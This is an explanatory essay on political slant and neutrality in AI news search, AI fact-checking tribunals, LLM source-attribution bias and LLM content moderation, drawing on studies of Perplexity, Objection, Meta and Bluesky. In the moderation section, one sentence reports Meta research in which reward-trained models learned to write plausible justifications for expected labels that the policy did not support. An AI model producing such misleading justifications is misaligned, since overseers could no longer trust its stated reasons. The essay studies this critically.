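| What "Hunter Biden's laptop" refers to | A computer linked to Joe Biden's son, whose contents became an issue in the 2020 campaign |
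| Whether Hillary Clinton was ever charged with a crime | No |
| Whether the new *Naked Gun* film is good | A matter of taste |

For every question, Fox News was either the most common source in Truth Search AI's answer or the only one. The tool's other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times, all conservative outlets. The public version of Perplexity cited Wikipedia, Reddit, YouTube, NPR, Esquire and Politico, among others, and shared no sources with Truth Search AI. Axios lists the sources for all seven answers together, so readers can't tell which outlets were cited for which question.

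The answers were mostly similar. An outlet's politics may matter less to someone who wants a short factual answer than to a reader who follows the links to learn more. The film question is the strongest evidence that any filter extended beyond politics, because nothing about a comedy calls for political sources.

Perplexity's spokesperson told Axios that Truth Social was a customer of its API, which lets other companies' programs send questions and receive answers. Customers can restrict the sources, and any restriction would be on Truth Social's side. Trump Media, which had sued Axios for defamation in 2023, did not reply to the outlet, and its announcement mentioned no limits. Nobody outside the two companies has seen the settings, so the filter is inferred from the results.

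It is fairly safe to infer that Truth Search AI's sources were restricted. Seven questions is a small test, and a logged-in account might get different results from an anonymous visitor. But eWeek's *Truth Search AI Launches Through Trump Media Partnership With Perplexity* mentions a separate test by The Verge, which also found that the tool kept returning to a small set of outlets, including Fox News. The lack of overlap between the tools' sources is weaker evidence than it looks, since AI search tools often cite different sources. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues sent 1,000 shopping queries to several AI tools and divided the number of sites that each shared with Google's top ten by the number that appeared in either. The average ranged from 4% for GPT-4o to 15% for Perplexity. Two tools with unrestricted sources could therefore easily share none over seven questions,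 but an unrestricted tool would be much less likely to draw on the same few conservative outlets for questions about an impeachment, a laptop and a comedy.

Users could click on the citations but could not find out whether the tool had excluded any outlets, or which ones. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, publish a list of how much they trust particular sources.

### Which outlets the general tools cite

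Truth Search AI's defenders could reply that the general tools have a slant too, and that one more source of news for conservatives only balances that slant. Several studies have measured which outlets those tools cite.

The largest count of news citations comes from *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025), which used 24,069 conversations from a website where people put a question to two AI search models and choose the better answer. The data, from March to May 2025, covered 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity and contained 366,087 citations, of which 9% went to news outlets. Yang rated each outlet's political leaning on a scale built from more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts researchers had matched to voter registration records. The scale runs from −1, for an outlet that only Democrats share, to +1, for one that only Republicans share. Yang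 called outlets below −0.33 left-leaning and those above 0.33 right-leaning.

| Company | Most cited news site | Share of news citations going to the top 20 sites | To left-leaning outlets | To right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reuters (22.8%) | 67.3% | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Google | indiatimes.com (4.3%) | 31.9% | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | BBC (3.2%) | 28.5% | 23.6% | 1.2% |

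The shortage of right-leaning outlets persists when Yang adjusts for the kind of question, the user's country and the length of the answer. But most of the citations, about 85% at OpenAI and roughly three-quarters at the other two, went to outlets he classes as centrist. These include The New York Times, CNN and The Guardian, which many conservatives would put on the left. If his cut-off were lower than 0.33, some of these outlets would count as left-leaning, and the same citations would look more partisan.

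A lean in the citations could also reflect a preference for accuracy, if the outlets that check their facts best have more Democratic readers. Yang finds that around nine in ten news citations from all three companies went to outlets with high quality ratings. Those ratings combine lists from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and academic researchers, so they already depend on people's judgments of quality. A conservative who distrusts those raters won't be persuaded, and the citation counts can't settle the dispute.

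*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI tools with ordinary Google and Bing on 55,936 queries, mostly from topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025. The study scored the cited sites from −10 (left) to +10 (right) using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. All eight services, including the two ordinary search engines, averaged below zero, so the left lean is not unique to AI. It may come partly from the web or from the raters.

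Zhang and colleagues also report that Grok was the least neutral, because only 16% of its responses had an average score of exactly zero. This result depends heavily on the definition of neutrality. An answer that cites one extreme outlet on each side counts as neutral, but one that cites a single outlet rated −0.5 does not. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its responses, so when it did cite, it often had too few sources for opposite leanings to cancel out.

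Outlets' contracts can matter as much as their politics. For *Revealed* (2026), researchers at the think tank IPPR put 100 British news queries to ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, which returned more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT cited The Guardian, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers. It never cited the BBC, Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet, which has tried to block AI companies from its content. Google's AI Overviews cited the BBC in more than half of their answers, though Google produced an overview for only 61 of the 100 queries. Perplexity cited the BBC in 36% of its answers. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, notes that it did so even though the BBC blocks its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages.

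A British reader who asked ChatGPT for the news would often get The Guardian but, in IPPR's sample, rarely The Telegraph (4%) and never the Daily Mail. A commercial deal and a publisher's refusal can produce a political lean even if nobody at OpenAI intended it or judged The Guardian more truthful.

Tobitt reports that, on average, 34% of each tool's journalistic citations went to a single news brand. Economists measure this concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares. Ten equal brands would score 1,000 in total, while a brand with 34% contributes 1,156 by itself. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, calculated the index for IPPR's four tools and found each far more concentrated than television, newspapers or any way of getting news online was in Britain in 2017. He warns that the comparison is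 not like for like, because the 2017 figures come mostly from tracking what people read, and the new figures from queries that researchers wrote.

Zhang and colleagues found that AI tools spread their citations slightly more evenly than Google and Bing did. That may not hold for news, because they counted every kind of website, and entertainment and sport featured heavily in their queries. A tool can cite a wide range of sites about films and still depend on a few publishers for news.

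The general tools show their users very little from right-leaning outlets, as a defender of Truth Search AI could fairly point out, but that does not make Truth Search AI neutral. Truth Social's users saw four outlets in Axios's test, while Perplexity's own models cited 1,430 different news sites in Yang's data. Axios's test had only seven questions, so it can't show how many outlets Truth Search AI draws on altogether. Users may not correct the problem by choosing better tools. In 1,534 of Yang's head-to-head comparisons, people preferred longer answers, and neither the politics nor the quality of the news sources had a detectable effect on their choice.

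### Objection's tribunal

Objection, which launched on 15 April 2026, sold verdicts on journalism. Its founder is Aron D'Souza, a lawyer who helped arrange the lawsuit that bankrupted the gossip site Gawker in 2016. The billionaire Peter Thiel secretly paid for that case and also backed Objection. D'Souza called the company a "private AI tribunal".

Anyone could pay Objection to challenge a published claim. SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media* gives the minimum fee as $2,000, while The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* reports prices from $2,500 to $5,000 on different parts of the site. Objection notified the writer, who could reply with evidence or a correction. Human investigators, among them former CIA and FBI agents and journalists, gathered material using the company's software. Objection then gave the evidence to a jury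 of language models from several companies, inside what The Intercept calls a proprietary AI system, and published the verdict permanently. The verdict was binding arbitration if both sides agreed in advance. If the journalist refused to take part, Objection still published a non-binding verdict.

The rubric ranked evidence by how close it was to the event. Documents, court filings, emails and transaction records counted most, and anonymous sources "lacking a traceable origin" counted least. The company also offered an "Honor Index", which it presented as a measure of a journalist's credibility.

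In defending this, D'Souza told The Intercept that few Americans trust the media, that a handful of families own much of it, and that an article contains only a small part of what its reporter knows. He wanted the underlying material published, as scientists publish data. He thought anonymous sources give great power to people who never have to answer for what they say. He told SAN that human judges are overworked and fallible, while an AI applies the rules consistently and does not get hungry, tired or distracted by a litigant's looks. He also said he made the algorithms public.

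Some of this is right. Readers can't question an unnamed source, and some anonymous sources lie. A written ranking of evidence is also easier to criticise than an editor's instinct. To support his view of judges, D'Souza cited a paper by two University of Chicago legal scholars in which an AI relied on precedent in 99% of its decisions and human judges did so in 61% of theirs. But The Intercept quotes the scholars as saying that the model decided cases "like law students". They argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome.

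Press-freedom groups objected to how the rubric would treat sources. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation, told SAN that an automated system is biased because people "determine what it should or shouldn't prioritize". Her example was a story in The Atlantic about heavy drinking and unexplained absences by Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, who denied the allegations and sued for $250 million. The story relied on more than two dozen people, none of whom spoke on the record. D'Souza thought Objection was well suited to this kind of dispute. Under its ranking, all of those people could fall into the lowest class of evidence, while any email or official record that Patel produced would fall into the highest. Even if the models were impartial, the rubric would still favour whoever holds the documents, which in a story about a powerful institution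 is usually the institution.

An anonymous source can be "traceable" to a newspaper but not to Objection. Newspapers normally know who their anonymous sources are, and SAN's own policy requires both the reporter and an editor to know the name. Objection would not know it unless the reporter revealed it. A journalist who wanted a good verdict would therefore have a reason to expose a source, and sources who knew this would have a reason to keep quiet. When SAN asked about an Iranian dissident who would risk death by speaking openly, D'Souza said he admired people with the courage to speak publicly. He did not deny that Objection might deter whistleblowers.

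One of Objection's cases concerned Hannah Broughton of The Mirror, who had repeated a report that Amazon employees had to work around a colleague's dead body. The Intercept found that the investigator on the case was anonymous. D'Souza said that a rich and powerful person might otherwise try to bribe the investigator, and that Objection would publish the name when the investigation ended. That is a good reason for anonymity, but newspapers protect people who talk about the rich and powerful for a similar reason.

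The same case shows how much a verdict depends on which evidence is included. The Mirror had credited the report to The Western Edge, an investigative outlet. Objection's evidence included other publications that had repeated the story, such as People magazine, but not the original article, so even a model that weighed the evidence perfectly would have been relying on secondhand reports.

Customers chose many of the cases the tribunal examined, although D'Souza said the company picked some of the early ones itself. If the Honor Index rests on cases that customers pay to bring, a reporter who covers billionaires will face more challenges than one who covers gardening, regardless of their accuracy, just as an outlet with more stories on a watchdog's list will have more recorded errors. Some cases also turned on definitions as well as facts. One concerned Senator Bernie Sanders's statement that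 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, is a war criminal. To judge that statement, the tribunal has to decide what the term means before it can weigh any documents.

Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told SAN that Objection would chill press freedom and send mobs after journalists. She was less worried that it would make its judgments seem objective, because she doubted that anyone would take it seriously. Many of Objection's critics are journalists, who have a stake in the matter because they would be its defendants. Still, D'Souza weakened his own case by describing Objection as a "natural extension" of the Gawker lawsuit. Hulk Hogan, the wrestler whose suit Thiel financed, sued Gawker for publishing part of a sex tape. The tape was genuine, so a tribunal that tests only whether a claim is accurate would presumably have found for Gawker.

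In late May 2026 Objection took its site down and posted a notice that it was rebuilding for "an epistemic and primary sourced future". D'Souza told The Intercept that customers had asked for more complex investigations and were willing to pay much more for them. The site had earlier promised everyone a fast and affordable remedy. In July, Here & Now's radio item *Objection* (2026) called the company an "AI appeals court for the rich". The item was about Gary Baum, a Hollywood Reporter writer who was baffled to receive one of the company's notices.

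### Ratings that change with the author's name

In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times introduced Insights, an AI feature that labels the political viewpoint of opinion pieces and presents other views beside them. Patrick Soon-Shiong, the paper's owner, also wanted a "bias meter", which never launched. TheWrap added a note to its article *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter* to distinguish the two. Insights caused trouble with a note on Gustavo Arellano's column about the Ku Klux Klan. According to the Insights note, some local accounts had presented the Klan of the 1920s as a product of white Protestant culture rather than "an explicitly hate-driven movement", and these accounts minimised the threat. Many news reports left out the part about minimising the threat. The paper removed the note from the column and kept the feature.

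Anyone who builds such a feature has to decide whether the model should know which outlet published an article. An outlet's name alone can change what a model does. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found that language models cited left-leaning outlets more often than older retrieval methods did. In controlled experiments, this preference followed the outlet's reputation rather than the article's slant. The models could identify an outlet's politics from its name almost perfectly, but had trouble telling an article's politics from its text.

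*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) is the most detailed test of this with authors' names. It asked four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, the Chinese company DeepSeek's Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and the French company Mistral's large model) for the right position on 24 disputed topics, such as vaccine mandates, Taiwan's sovereignty and media freedom. Each model wrote 50 short statements per topic, for a total of 4,800. Every model then rated every statement once under each of ten conditions, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), with a brief explanation. This produced 192,000 ratings.

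Only the description of the author changed between conditions. The prompt named no author in the blind condition. In the others, it said the text was "written by a person", "a person from China", "a person from France" or one of the models, for example, whether or not that was true. Germani and Spitale measured bias as the average rating in a condition minus the average in the blind condition, so any difference comes from the label or from chance.

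When the prompt named no source, the models gave average ratings above 90%, whichever model had written the text. When the prompt attributed the statements to a person from China, ratings fell in all four models. Across all topics, DeepSeek's ratings fell the most, by about 6 percentage points. On the three topics in international relations (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), DeepSeek's ratings fell by 24 points and Grok 2's by 14. Ratings from OpenAI's model fell by less than 3 points, and Mistral's fall of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

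Some individual cases were much more extreme than these averages. DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese author should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 rated a plea for universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", because the proposal did not match the American system. Both models seem to have judged whether the statement suited its supposed author rather than whether it was right.

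Germani and Spitale, too, explain the pattern as a shortcut rather than hostility to Chinese people. The models judged whether a view was typical of the author's country, although the prompt did not tell them to. The effect also varied by topic. DeepSeek rated statements on Gaza slightly higher when they were attributed to a Chinese author. On environmental topics, attribution to China made no visible difference.

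The large model effects on a few topics matter more for a news product than the small average, since people are most likely to want a neutral judge on subjects like Taiwan and Ukraine. The size of the effect on current models is unknown, because all four models tested date from late 2024 or early 2025. The University of Zurich's public summary, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, reports a fall of "up to 75 percent" for DeepSeek on subjects such as Taiwan. That is far above the 24-point average for the three international topics, so it should not be taken as typical.

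The summary's title also overstates what the experiment can show, even with its qualification that the bias appears once the source is revealed. The four models' high agreement when no author was named does not show that they are unbiased. They may share a slant, and they were rating statements that they or very similar models had written as the right position. Objection's jury has the same limitation, since models from several companies can outvote one model's eccentric reading but can't correct a mistake they all make.

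The university suggests running an evaluation twice, with and without the source, and comparing the results. This is easy to do and would show whether the source changes the rating, but it doesn't settle which rating to use. For an essay or a job application, the rating made without the source is usually the better choice. A news checker often needs to know whether a claim came from a court filing, a government spokesman or a stranger online, so somebody has to decide which facts about a source the model may see and how much each should count.

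## Content moderation by language model

Social networks judge far more text than any news checker, and they have long used machines for most of it. Early filters searched for banned words or for copies of images already removed from the platform. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that followed. The platform wrote guidelines, people labelled a large set of posts according to them, and engineers trained a model, called a classifier, on those labels to sort new posts. If the guidelines changed, the old labels no longer matched them, and relabelling everything was often impractical.

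In the newer approach, "policy as prompt", the platform puts its written policy and the post into a language model's prompt and asks whether the post breaks the policy. The platform can change a rule by editing a sentence. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) give Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as examples in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*.

When a classifier learned from thousands of labels, the other labels diluted one person's misreading of the rules. A prompt is convenient but lacks this protection. Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing paragraphs with bullet points, or changing the capitalization, altered a model's answers. Neumann and colleagues add that the platform's policy is only one layer of instructions. The company that built the model has its own, which take priority, so the platform can't be sure that the model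 will follow its rules.

### How the wording changes what comes down

Suppose a platform defines hate speech as any post that contains a slur. A council candidate shares a screenshot of an abusive message she received, and the model removes it. If someone adds an exception for people who quote abuse to condemn it, her post stays up. Similarly, if the policy bans attacks on people for their race, sex or religion, a post that calls all socialists vermin breaks no rule until someone adds "political belief" to the definition. Examples in the prompt can also change the model's decisions, but less visibly. If the prompt includes a cartoon mocking a bishop as a post to leave up, the model may treat mockery of other clergy as acceptable too.

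In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) measured such effects on Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. They labelled 4,000 posts themselves, including a random sample of 1,000, of which 2.7% broke the rules. They then gave several models prompts containing more and more of the policy. The shortest prompt had 242 words describing labels such as "rude" or "intolerance". Longer ones added the reasons for the rules, or 1,198 words of detail on what each label covers and exempts.

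Given only the label descriptions, the models flagged far more of the random posts than the researchers had. Adding details to the prompt roughly halved the flagging, though about 95% of a model's decisions stayed the same from one prompt to another. Where only a few posts in a hundred break the rules, changing a few verdicts can halve the removals.

The exceptions that made this difference came from the rules of Hive, the company whose software applies several of Bluesky's labels automatically. Majumdar and colleagues used Hive's rules because Bluesky does not publish the ones its human moderators follow. Users would not have found these exceptions in Bluesky's own guidelines.

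The researchers also tried replacing the policy's details with examples, ten per label, from posts that Bluesky had already moderated. When they chose typical examples, the best models did about as well as with written rules. When they kept the policy the same but chose the examples that most resembled the post under review, the models flagged too many posts, especially as "rude".

Even when given the full policy, two models could apply it differently. Gemma 4, from Google, and Qwen 3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, usually agreed, but Gemma labelled some posts "rude" that Qwen labelled safe. When the researchers asked each model to cite the policy, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers independently judged which decision was better, and agreed in only 40% of these cases. On another post, a crude insult to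 Christ and to the reader, Gemma chose "intolerance" and Qwen chose "rude". One researcher accepted both answers, and the other preferred Gemma's.

These citations help a reader see where a policy is ambiguous, but they may not show why a model decided as it did. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from Meta's AI researchers, reports that models rewarded for correct labels learned to write plausible justifications for the expected label, even when the policy did not support them.

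Training can also outweigh the text of the prompt. Meta built Llama Guard around its own list of harms. When Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy instead, it flagged fewer harmless posts but still did worse than the general-purpose model it came from.

### Meta's shift in 2026

On 19 March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would rely more on language models and less on outside moderation firms. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), one of those firms is Accenture. Accenture had also supplied the reviewers for Trending Topics.

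According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company's new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online and apply policies "more accurately and consistently". Meta reports that in early tests, one system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It says another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details, none of which any review team had noticed. Meta does not call the systems neutral, though it says it checks them for fairness. It also says that only enforcement is changing, not its Community Standards, the public rules for posts, which assures users that the systems bring no views of their own.

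heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a June report in the Financial Times that language models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company planned to raise this to nine in ten for some kinds of content by the end of the year. This is not half of all moderation, since older software had long handled many posts that no person reviewed. In Meta's tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. People familiar with the plans said the main aim was to save billions of dollars for AI investment, which Meta denied.

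Some Meta employees thought the company was introducing AI moderation too fast. One told a newspaper that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that the only way to appeal a mistaken ban is often through more AI. Both could be true if many users never reach the final decision.

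### What agreement with reviewers can show

To say that a model made 13% fewer errors, Meta needs a right answer for each post, so it compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. According to Liu and colleagues, in the company's moderation research, policy makers label a few hundred examples and then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers to label more in the same way. An error is a decision that differs from the label these people would give.

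That is a sensible way to test whether a model applies Meta's policy, but it can't show whether the policy is neutral. If a platform banned insults to believers but allowed insults to atheists, and its experts applied the rule faithfully, a model that agreed with them on every post would score 100%. It would score 100% again if the platform reversed the rule and the experts and model applied the new one.

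Measuring how often a model agrees with human reviewers can also miss biases that are not in the written rules. Meta trained its models on past decisions by human reviewers. If those reviewers tended to allow jokes about one group but remove similar jokes about another, a model could learn the same habit, and its decisions would look accurate when compared with those of reviewers who share it. A better check would compare the model's decisions on posts that are identical except for the group mentioned.

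Meta's own figures also depend on its reviewers. In late 2025, the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram, meaning the share of views that go to such content, appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to changes in reviewer training and procedures, which altered how people labelled the samples. Meta now plans to use AI to help measure prevalence as well. If similar models both remove posts and estimate how much bad content remains, both numbers could omit a kind of post that all the models misread.

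Accuracy and consistency are still worth having, since a platform should apply the rules it publishes. But a promise to keep standards unchanged covers only the text of those rules. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The comparison of Gemma and Qwen shows that such a switch can change verdicts even when the policy stays the same.

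### Seven systems and 125 groups

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested moderation systems on more than 1.3 million sentences they generated from templates, about 960,000 of them hostile and the rest neutral or friendly. The hostile sentences applied an abusive phrase to "all" or "some" members of a group, and nearly all added a mild or strong call to exclude or harm the group. The 125 groups included races, religions, occupations and political camps, some under neutral names and some under slurs. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so a difference in score between two groups comes from how a system treats the group's name.

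Seven systems scored the sentences. Three were dedicated moderation tools from OpenAI, Mistral and Google, and four were general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). Each gave a score from 0 to 1 for hate speech, except Google's Perspective, which scored toxicity. The average over all the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation tool. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The systems agreed most about the worst slurs. They agreed less about groups defined by education, class or interests than about groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation.

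The scores for "Christians" and "woke people" show two kinds of disagreement. Six of the systems compare as follows:

| System | Hostile sentences about Christians | The same sentences about "woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation tool | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
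| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Google Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 0.382 for Christians and 0.526 for "woke people". These gaps need careful interpretation because the systems' scores are not in the same unit. A moderation tool's score is its confidence that a sentence breaks a rule, while the language models rated sentences on a scale that Fasching and Lelkes gave them. A 0.6 from one system may mean the same as a 0.8 from another.

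The last column avoids that problem because it compares each system only with itself. OpenAI's tool scored hostile sentences about Christians far higher than the same sentences about "woke people", while Mistral's tool gave both nearly the same scores. Many laws and platform rules protect religion but not political opinion, so OpenAI's gap may be what such a rule requires. Someone who thinks abuse is equally bad whatever the victim believes would prefer Mistral's scores. Neither tool is neutral between these views, and a platform that uses either one adopts the view its scores reflect.

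The systems also used different cut-offs for flagging a sentence. Judging from the data, OpenAI's tool flagged sentences that scored above about 0.40 and Mistral's flagged those above about 0.63, though neither company explained its choice. The general language models had no single cut-off. Mistral Large, for example, flagged sentences about Christians and "woke people" at a score of about 0.4, but sentences about Asians only at about 0.5.

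The systems also disagreed about positive sentences. Mistral's tool gave praise for white nationalists a hate speech score above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.02. A policy should decide whether praise for a racist movement is hate speech, and the tools' makers had decided it in opposite ways.

Fasching and Lelkes left a definition of hate speech out of their prompts to see which definition each model would apply by default. The results therefore show what happens when a platform asks for "hate speech" without defining it, as Justin Fox did with DEI. Giving the models a full policy would probably narrow the differences, as the general agreement between Gemma and Qwen suggests. The test sentences were artificial and in English, and the models are now two years old. The Annenberg School's summary, *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, notes that Facebook, Instagram and X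 do not make clear which models they use. Fasching thinks it "highly likely" that they use or are seriously considering these or similar ones.

### Political personas

*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) found that "censored" models, which have heavy safety training, judged hate speech correctly 69.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for "uncensored" models, which have very little. The test covered both open and veiled hate speech, and the models were told to adopt political personas. The uncensored models' verdicts also shifted more with the persona. These results count against some people's hope that a model without its maker's safety training would judge more objectively because nobody has taught it what to find offensive.

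The advantage is modest, at five points. In an earlier version of the paper, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) put the censored models at 78.7%, and the gap was almost 15 points. All the models struggled with irony, did better for some target groups than for others, and were so overconfident that their stated certainty was of little use. Resisting a persona also doesn't make a model neutral, because a model that gives the same verdict whatever character it plays may have a fixed slant.

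Overall accuracy can hide a political slant. Gianluca Demartini's team at the University of Queensland (2026) gave language models 400 personas with extreme political positions, drawn from a database of 200,000 invented people. The personas hardly changed how accurately the models detected hate speech, but they did change precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that are flagged). *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that in two larger models, left-wing and right-wing personas were each more sensitive to hate speech against their own side.

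Suppose 100 hateful posts attack the left and 100 attack the right. One model misses 10 of those against the left and 30 of those against the right, and another does the reverse. Each catches 160 of the 200, so a company that publishes only the total would report the same performance for both.

### Where to put the cut-off

A platform also has to decide how sure a model must be before it removes a post. Take a million posts, of which 1%, or 10,000, break the rules. The same model, with the same policy, gives these results at two cut-offs:

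| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Violating posts left up | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Permitted posts removed | 19,800 | 1,980 |
| Precision | 31% | 75% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy over all posts | 97.9% | 99.4% |

A system that removed nothing would be 99% accurate, because 99% of the posts are fine, so accuracy alone does not justify the high cut-off, even though it seems to favour it. Accuracy also gives equal weight to a missed violation and a wrongful removal, which few people would do for every kind of post.

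Moving from the high cut-off to the low one removes 3,000 more violating posts and 17,820 more permitted ones, or about six wrongful removals for each extra violation caught. The low cut-off is better only if leaving up one violating post is worse than wrongly removing about six permitted ones. Most people would accept that trade for credible death threats, but probably not for rude jokes. Someone who mostly fears harassment and someone who mostly fears censorship can accept every number in the table and still choose different cut-offs.

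The trade-off also depends on how common violations are. If 10% of the posts broke the rules and the model made mistakes at the same rates, the low cut-off would add only about one wrongful removal for every two extra violations caught. A cut-off that suits a forum with a lot of abuse could be far too low for a gardening group where violations are rare.

On the random Bluesky posts, the platform's own system was never wrong when it flagged a post, but it caught only 12% of the violations. With the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 caught 67%, though nearly half of its flags were wrong. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that Gemini did much better, scoring 0.60 against 0.22 on F1, a measure that gives equal weight to precision and recall. A platform that cared mainly about not silencing people could reasonably prefer Bluesky's system. The random sample contained fewer than 30 violating posts,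 so Bluesky's perfect precision is based on about three flags.

Liu and colleagues describe how, at Meta, a model estimates the probability that a post breaks the policy and engineers choose the threshold that meets a target for precision, recall or cost. One of the researchers' main measures is a model's recall at 90% precision, which means accepting in advance that one removal in ten will be wrong. Models that reason before answering tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. The researchers got more usable scores by averaging several answers to the same question.

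Meta has reported wrongful removals in two ways. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the precision of its enforcement in mid-2026 as around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. For an earlier quarter, Meta said that less than 0.1% of all content on the two services was "removed incorrectly". The second figure looks far better because it divides the mistakes by everything people posted, which ran to hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million.

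Meta deliberately moved its cut-offs in January 2025, when it announced steps to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) was reporting a drop of more than 75% in enforcement mistakes in the United States. A "mistake" here means a wrongful removal, not a harmful post that stays up. Social Media Today objected that the summary was misleading, because less enforcement means that more harm gets through. Meta also publishes estimates of how much violating content people see, and says they have stayed level for most categories. Those estimates are the right evidence for the dispute, though they depend on the same reviewers' labels.

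### The list of dangerous organisations

Some of Meta's rules depend on who a post is about. The company bans support for "dangerous" organisations and individuals, and keeps a list of those the ban covers. The same words about two similar groups can therefore have different consequences if only one is on the list. A language model that enforces the rule must either be given the names or rely on its training to decide who is dangerous.

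In January 2021 the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on a post that Facebook had removed for a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. The user said he had meant it as a comment on Donald Trump's presidency. Facebook kept a list of people and treated quoting any of them as support unless the user made clear that it was not, but its public rules did not include the list. The Board restored the post and asked Facebook to publish the list, or at least examples from it. The Board has since studied chatbots in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*

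Another of the Board's cases that year showed how easily a company can lose an exception to its own rules. Instagram had removed a post about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. Internal guidance from 2017 allowed people to discuss the prison conditions of listed individuals, but the company accidentally left it out when it moved to a new review system in 2018. Reviewers worked without the guidance for three years, and users could not object because they had never seen it.

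The list became known in October 2021, when The Intercept published a leaked version with more than 4,000 names. They included armed groups, charities, musicians and people long dead. Critics pointed out that the terrorism category, which carried the strictest rules, consisted largely of Middle Eastern and South Asian groups, while mostly white American militias were in a tier with looser rules. The company said the leaked version was incomplete, and that it kept the list secret because the groups try to evade its rules and publication could endanger staff.

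The first reason is weaker than it looks for well-known groups, which can tell they are listed when their pages vanish. The danger to staff is a stronger reason. But neither explains why Meta doesn't tell users which listed name their removed post mentioned.

Meta considered the Board's request but declined to publish the list. In March 2026, Meta said it had committed to carrying out, or exploring whether it could carry out, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered. That percentage counts every recommendation equally, whether it is for a clearer notification or a published list. EU law requires Meta to report on its moderation, but figures on removals don't show who is on the list.

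On the day it announced the move to AI, Meta said it was changing its definition of "Violence Inducing Entities", a category in its dangerous-organisations policy. It will now remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, when the content also contains signs of a threat. The notice names only those two. Social Media Today had already observed that Meta was acting less often against dangerous organisations after the 2025 changes. The drop could come from a higher cut-off, a shorter list of organisations or fewer offending posts, and outsiders can't tell which without the list.

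## Credit scoring

Credit scoring has a better claim to objectivity than content moderation, because a lender can eventually check its judgment against whether the borrower repaid. The claim even has legal force in the United States, where a lender whose scoring system meets certain statistical standards may use a fact about applicants that other lenders may not.

### "Empirically derived" and "judgmental"

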